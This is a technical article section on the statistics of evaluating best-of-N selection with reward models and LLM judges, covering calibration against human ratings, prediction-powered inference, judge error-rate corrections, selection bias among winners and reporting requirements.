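If the reward model that selects the answers also grades them, best-of-N will appear to work even when it doesn't. Even a scorer that assigned random numbers would show a gain of 1.77 standard deviations at $N = 16$. Among the five good metaphors, selection raises the average reward score from 1.44 to 1.90, while the human rating falls from 3.82 to 3.80.

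A second scorer helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose each score equals true quality plus a normally distributed error, both scorers have a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$ with quality, and their errors have a correlation of $c$. The second scorer then overstates the gain by a factor of

$$\frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{true gain}} = 1 + c\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1\right)$$

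With $\rho = 0.5$, grading with the same model that made the selection ($c = 1$) makes the gain look four times as large as it is. Grading with a second scorer that shares half of that model's error ($c = 0.5$) makes it look 2.5 times as large as it is.

The second scorer should therefore be trained on different data if possible. Reward models often share datasets. ArmoRM, which Verma and colleagues used for selection, was trained partly on HelpSteer, the dataset in which raters favoured predictable answers. Another reward model trained on HelpSteer might also score predictable answers higher, and so agree with ArmoRM's selections. Verma and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini grade the truthfulness of the selected answers, which is a more independent test. By contrast, the main chart for DQO uses reward scores to measure quality.

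Li, Zhang and colleagues trained with one reward model and had other models judge quality, but their measure of variety was less independent, because their training classifier and NoveltyBench's learned from the same labels. A model that exploits mistakes in one classifier could therefore get a high count from the other. Having people sort a few dozen pools of responses into groups would test this.

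A fair check also needs new prompts and a scorer that wasn't used to choose $N$, $\beta$ or any other setting. For each prompt, the researcher should compare several winners, each from a fresh pool, with the same number of random answers. Raters should see both sets without knowing which is which, and judge the quality of each answer separately from the number of different ideas in the set.

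## Correcting the scores with a small human sample

A reward model or AI judge can score thousands of answers, but its average score may be too high or too low. A few hundred human ratings are often enough to correct that average. They help much less with choosing the best answer, because correcting the average usually doesn't change which answer scores highest.

### What calibration changes

Calibration uses answers that have both proxy scores and human ratings to learn how to predict ratings from scores. The simplest version fits a straight line, which for the six metaphors predicts a rating of 2.88 plus 0.62 times the reward score. Another common version, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Where higher-scored answers have lower ratings, it replaces those answers' ratings with their average.

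| Answer | Human rating | Straight line | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (river) | 3.80 | 4.05 | 3.82 |
| A2 (river) | 3.60 | 3.92 | 3.82 |
| A3 (river) | 3.70 | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| A4 (weaver) | 3.90 | 3.62 | 3.82 |
| A5 (thief) | 4.10 | 3.43 | 3.82 |
| A6 (muddled) | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.10 |

Every column averages 3.53, so both methods get the average right. But the straight-line conversion still ranks A1 first and the thief fifth, as any strictly increasing conversion would.

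Isotonic regression can create ties, and here it assigns all five good metaphors the same prediction. Picking one of them at random gives an average rating of 3.82, slightly better than A1's 3.80, but only because this reward model ranks the good answers in nearly reverse order. With a better scorer, the ties would discard useful information. It is safer to select by the raw scores and use the calibrated ones only to report averages.

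### Adding length or the model's identity

Calibration can change the order of the answers if it uses something besides the score. Suppose human ratings show that a reward model's scores are too high by 0.05 per word. If A1 has 30 words and the thief has 8, their corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.5, and the thief moves ahead of A1. If the thief were the longer answer, the same correction would push it further behind. A correction estimated over many prompts can also be wrong for a particular one, since people may want detail in a legal explanation and brevity in a metaphor.

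In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan compared five model set-ups and added answer length to the calibration. The share of set-up pairs ranked correctly rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in estimated quality also rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale of 0 to 1. They didn't test whether the correction helps choose among answers to the same prompt.

CHARM, Zhu and colleagues' method, corrects for the model that wrote the answer. If the overrated model's Arena rating (called an Elo rating) is $E_O$ and a reference model's is $E_R$, the overrated model's expected win rate is

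$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_O)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means a win rate of 64%. The researchers choose the score adjustment $\Delta$ to match this rate as closely as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R\big) \approx P$$

Here $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the scores of the two models' answers to prompt $i$. The experiment used 20,000 prompts and one pair of models, the overrated version of Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini.

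When all the candidates come from one model, the constant alone can't affect best-of-N because it shifts all their scores equally, but retraining the reward model on the adjusted labels can change which answer is selected. The reward model's input doesn't include who wrote an answer, so it has to learn which features of the text go with lower scores. The preferred answers contained 2.38 times as many emojis as the rejected ones in the original labels, but only 0.61 times as many in the adjusted labels. That may be an overcorrection, since nobody checked whether people disliked the emojis. The length ratio hardly changed (1.05 before and 1.06 after), so CHARM doesn't replace a length correction.

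The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench. "Mismatch" is the difference between the overrated model's win rate under the reward model and its expected win rate, divided by the larger of the two models' expected win rates.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Retrained, original labels | Retrained, adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
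| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Some of the gain over the original reward models, which Zhu and colleagues emphasise, comes from the extra training. Comparing the last two columns isolates the correction, which added 1.5 points for Skywork, 0.9 for FsfairX, 0.6 for GRM, 0.2 for BTRM and nothing for Mistral. BTRM had little bias to correct and ended slightly worse than it began. Using a separate constant for each of six kinds of prompt added another 0.9 points for Skywork, which suggests that one constant per model is too crude. The correction also brought predicted win rates closer to the Arena's for two models left out of the calibration. However, Elo ratings describe whole models, so they can't show which individual answers a reward model overrates.

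### Correcting an average

To estimate a model's average quality, it is enough to know how far the judge is off on average. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's mean over many answers and adds the mean difference between human and judge on a rated sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j)$$

$J$ is the judge's score, $H$ the human rating, $N$ the number of answers that only the judge scored and $n$ the number that both scored. The answers people rate have to be a random sample of the same kind of answers as those only the judge scored. If people rate only the cases that look difficult, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

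Suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale and the mean score is 7.4. On another 200 answers, people give a mean score of 6.6 and the judge gives 7.3. The judge's mean is 0.7 too high on those 200 answers, so the corrected mean for the 2,000 is 6.7.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate as

$$\frac{\sigma_J^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{H-J}^2}{n}$$

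If the standard deviations are 1.5 for the human ratings, 1.3 for the judge's scores and 1.2 for the difference, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.3^2}{2000} + \frac{1.2^2}{200}} = 0.090$$

The 200 human ratings alone would give a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{200} = 0.106$. Matching the corrected estimate's 0.090 without a judge would take about 280 human ratings, so using the judge saves about 80. If the 200 rated answers were among the 2,000, the corrected estimate's standard error would be 0.087.

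That is a modest saving for 2,000 judge calls, and more calls would barely increase it. About 90% of the variance comes from the second term, which depends on the number of human ratings, so even with unlimited judge scores the standard error would be 0.085. The saving depends mainly on how much less the difference varies than the human ratings do, here 1.2 against 1.5.

With a weak judge, the difference can vary more than the human ratings do. The standard deviations above imply a correlation of 0.64 between the judge's scores and the human ratings. If the correlation were 0.33, the average for the reward models tested on Infinity-Chat, the difference would have a standard deviation of 1.63 and the standard error would be 0.119, so the estimate would be less precise than one that ignored the judge.

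A weight $\lambda$ prevents this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

Here $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are the human and judge means on the rated answers, and $\bar J_N$ is the judge's mean on the others. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is 0.67, which gives an estimate of 6.67 and a standard error of 0.084.

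### The limit on savings

Even with the best weight and unlimited judge scores, the judge can't multiply the value of the human ratings by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and people over all the answers. At most, 200 ratings can be worth 224 when the correlation is 0.33, 339 when it is 0.64 and 1,053 when it is 0.9. Differences between prompts count towards this correlation, so a judge that is poor at selection can still be useful for estimating an average.

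Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit when both the judge and people give yes-or-no verdicts and the rated answers are a random sample. They also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. This condition describes the common situation in which an older model judges a newer, better one.

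A judge can agree with human labels often and still add little information. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the human labels in 82% of cases, and its average approval rate matches the model's accuracy. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed. Without those labels, the researcher can't show that the judge's average is right.

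In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the best possible factor stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers from MT-Bench. On multiple-choice questions with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but not above 2 for models near the judge's level. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

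A metaphor has no correct answer, so it's hard to say whether a judge is better at the task than the model it judges, but the correlation formula still applies. If a model wins half of its comparisons and the judge's error rates are equal in both directions, the judge's choices have a correlation of $2a - 1$ with people's choices, where $a$ is their agreement rate. At 70% agreement, 200 human labels are worth at most 238. Doubling their value takes about 85% agreement.

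### Reusing labels for another model

Researchers often want to label one model's answers and reuse the correction for others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction for yes-or-no verdicts that makes this possible under one condition. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all the answers, the corrected share of good ones is

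$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a model that is right 50% of the time gets a raw score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The formula recovers the true 50% and 90% from these scores.

The correction adds uncertainty because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are estimates. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points for the model that is right half the time, even with unlimited judge calls. Averaging 200 human labels of that model's answers would give a margin of 7 points. The correction is therefore worth using mainly when the labels already exist.

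The correction also requires the judge to make mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers. Suppose a second model is also right half the time, but its mistakes are more persuasive and the judge rejects only 50% of them. Its raw score is 70%, against 60% for the first model. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 67% for the second model and 50% for the first, which widens a false gap from 10 points to 17.

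In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such differences on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Fiedler measured judge quality by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, the shared correction ranked the better model below the worse one, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. In simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the difference in $J$ was large enough.

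Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model and comparing the values of $J$ before sharing a correction between models. This check requires some of the human labels that sharing was meant to avoid. A small measured difference also doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because there may have been too few labels to detect a larger one.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses the same kind of check for numerical scores. Landesberg and Narayan calibrate the judge on one model's answers, then collect perhaps 50 to 200 labels for each other model and test whether the average error is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or report no absolute score for that model. In their benchmark, three set-ups passed, while the calibrated scores for the deliberately unhelpful one were 0.31 too high on a scale of 0 to 1. The test can miss smaller errors. In the ten-point example above, auditing 50 answers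 would give a margin of error of 0.33 points.

They also report that labelling 5% of one set-up's answers was enough to put 99% of pairs in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. This is consistent with the limit of 2, because the method reuses one set-up's labels for the other four, and ranking set-ups that clearly differ in quality takes much less precision than full labelling provides. The scores treated as the truth came from GPT-5 rather than people, and each cost about 16 times as much as a judge call. Human ratings usually cost far more, so most of the budget would go to the audits, which need roughly 250 labels for calibration and another 200 to 800 for checking the other four set-ups.

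On 9,999 pairs from Chatbot Arena, Landesberg and Narayan's method gave intervals about nine times as narrow as Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no correction, partly because it used the judge's continuous scores. But when wins made up 30% or 70% of the labelled cases but about half of the cases to be estimated, the error of Landesberg and Narayan's method reached 0.14, while Lee and colleagues' correction stayed almost unbiased.

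### Why people must rate the winners

A correction estimated from random answers can fail for the answers that best-of-N selects. Selection favours answers that have both real quality and a judge error in their favour, so the winner's score overstates its quality more than a typical score does. For the metaphors, the straight line predicts the pool's average rating exactly but predicts 4.05 for A1, which people rated 3.80.

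Suppose the answers to each prompt vary as much as the whole collection in the ten-point example. In the normal model, the judge scores the best-of-4 winner 1.34 points above its mean score, while people rate the winner 0.99 points above their mean rating. Subtracting the usual 0.7 therefore leaves the estimate 0.35 points too high, almost four times its standard error. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the estimate would be 0.92 points too high.

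A calibration curve can account for this if it is also accurate for the highest scores, but a random sample contains little evidence about them. Only about 8 of 200 random answers would score as high as a typical best-of-16 winner. Isotonic regression also gives the same estimate to every answer above the highest labelled score.

In simulations by Schweisthal and colleagues, estimates based on an inaccurate predictor of quality were off by 0.05 at $N = 8$ and by 0.37 at $N = 256$, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The researchers' BoN-DR method adds a correction that reweights human ratings of random answers by score rank, which raised coverage to about 94%. But the corrected interval was almost nine times as wide at $N = 256$ as at $N = 8$, because few of the rated answers resembled those selected.

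The more direct solution is to run best-of-N on a random sample of prompts and have people rate the winners. They also rate one random answer to each prompt as a baseline. The prediction-powered formula then works for the winners and the random answers separately, each with its own correction. If $N$ changes, the winners change too and need new ratings.

Choosing the best of many systems inflates its result in the same way, so the chosen system needs fresh ratings too.

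### Grouping errors by prompt

The standard error of 0.090 assumes that every answer is independent, but a judge that misunderstands a prompt will probably misjudge all the answers to it. If there are $m$ answers per prompt and their errors have an intraclass correlation of $\kappa$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,\kappa$$

If the example has four answers per prompt and $\kappa$ is 0.5 for both terms of the variance, the variance is multiplied by 2.5 and the standard error rises from 0.090 to 0.142. The 200 human ratings then cover only 50 prompts. Rating one answer for each of 200 prompts would give a more precise estimate.

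The bootstrap accounts for the grouping of answers by prompt without a formula. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers and ratings for each one, and recalculates the result. After a thousand or more repeats, each with a new draw, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two systems on the same prompts, the researcher keeps both systems' answers together in each draw. If a few people do all the rating, how strict they are affects all the scores and adds error that resampling prompts doesn't capture.

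Confidence intervals have to account for uncertainty in the calibration curve. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Intervals that used calibrated scores and grouped errors by prompt, but treated the calibration curve as exact, contained it 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve in every draw and adding the average remaining error on the labelled answers raised this to between 93% and 99%. They measured the error on each labelled answer with a curve fitted without that answer's prompt. Otherwise the correction would be zero, because isotonic regression's errors on its own training data average zero.

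### What a report must state

A reader can check a judge-based result only if the report gives:

- the quantity it estimates, including whether the answers are random draws or best-of-N winners, and the value of $N$
- the exact version of the judge or reward model, with its instructions and settings
- who or what supplied the reference labels, how many ratings each answer got, and how the researchers chose the answers to label
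- the raw judge mean, the human mean on the labelled answers, the corrected result and the formula that connects them
- how well the judge agrees with people, separately for each model and within prompts if the scores select answers
- the number of prompts as well as answers, and whether the interval allows for grouping by prompt and for error in the calibration
- how many models, judges and values of $N$ the researchers tried, and whether the final ratings were new
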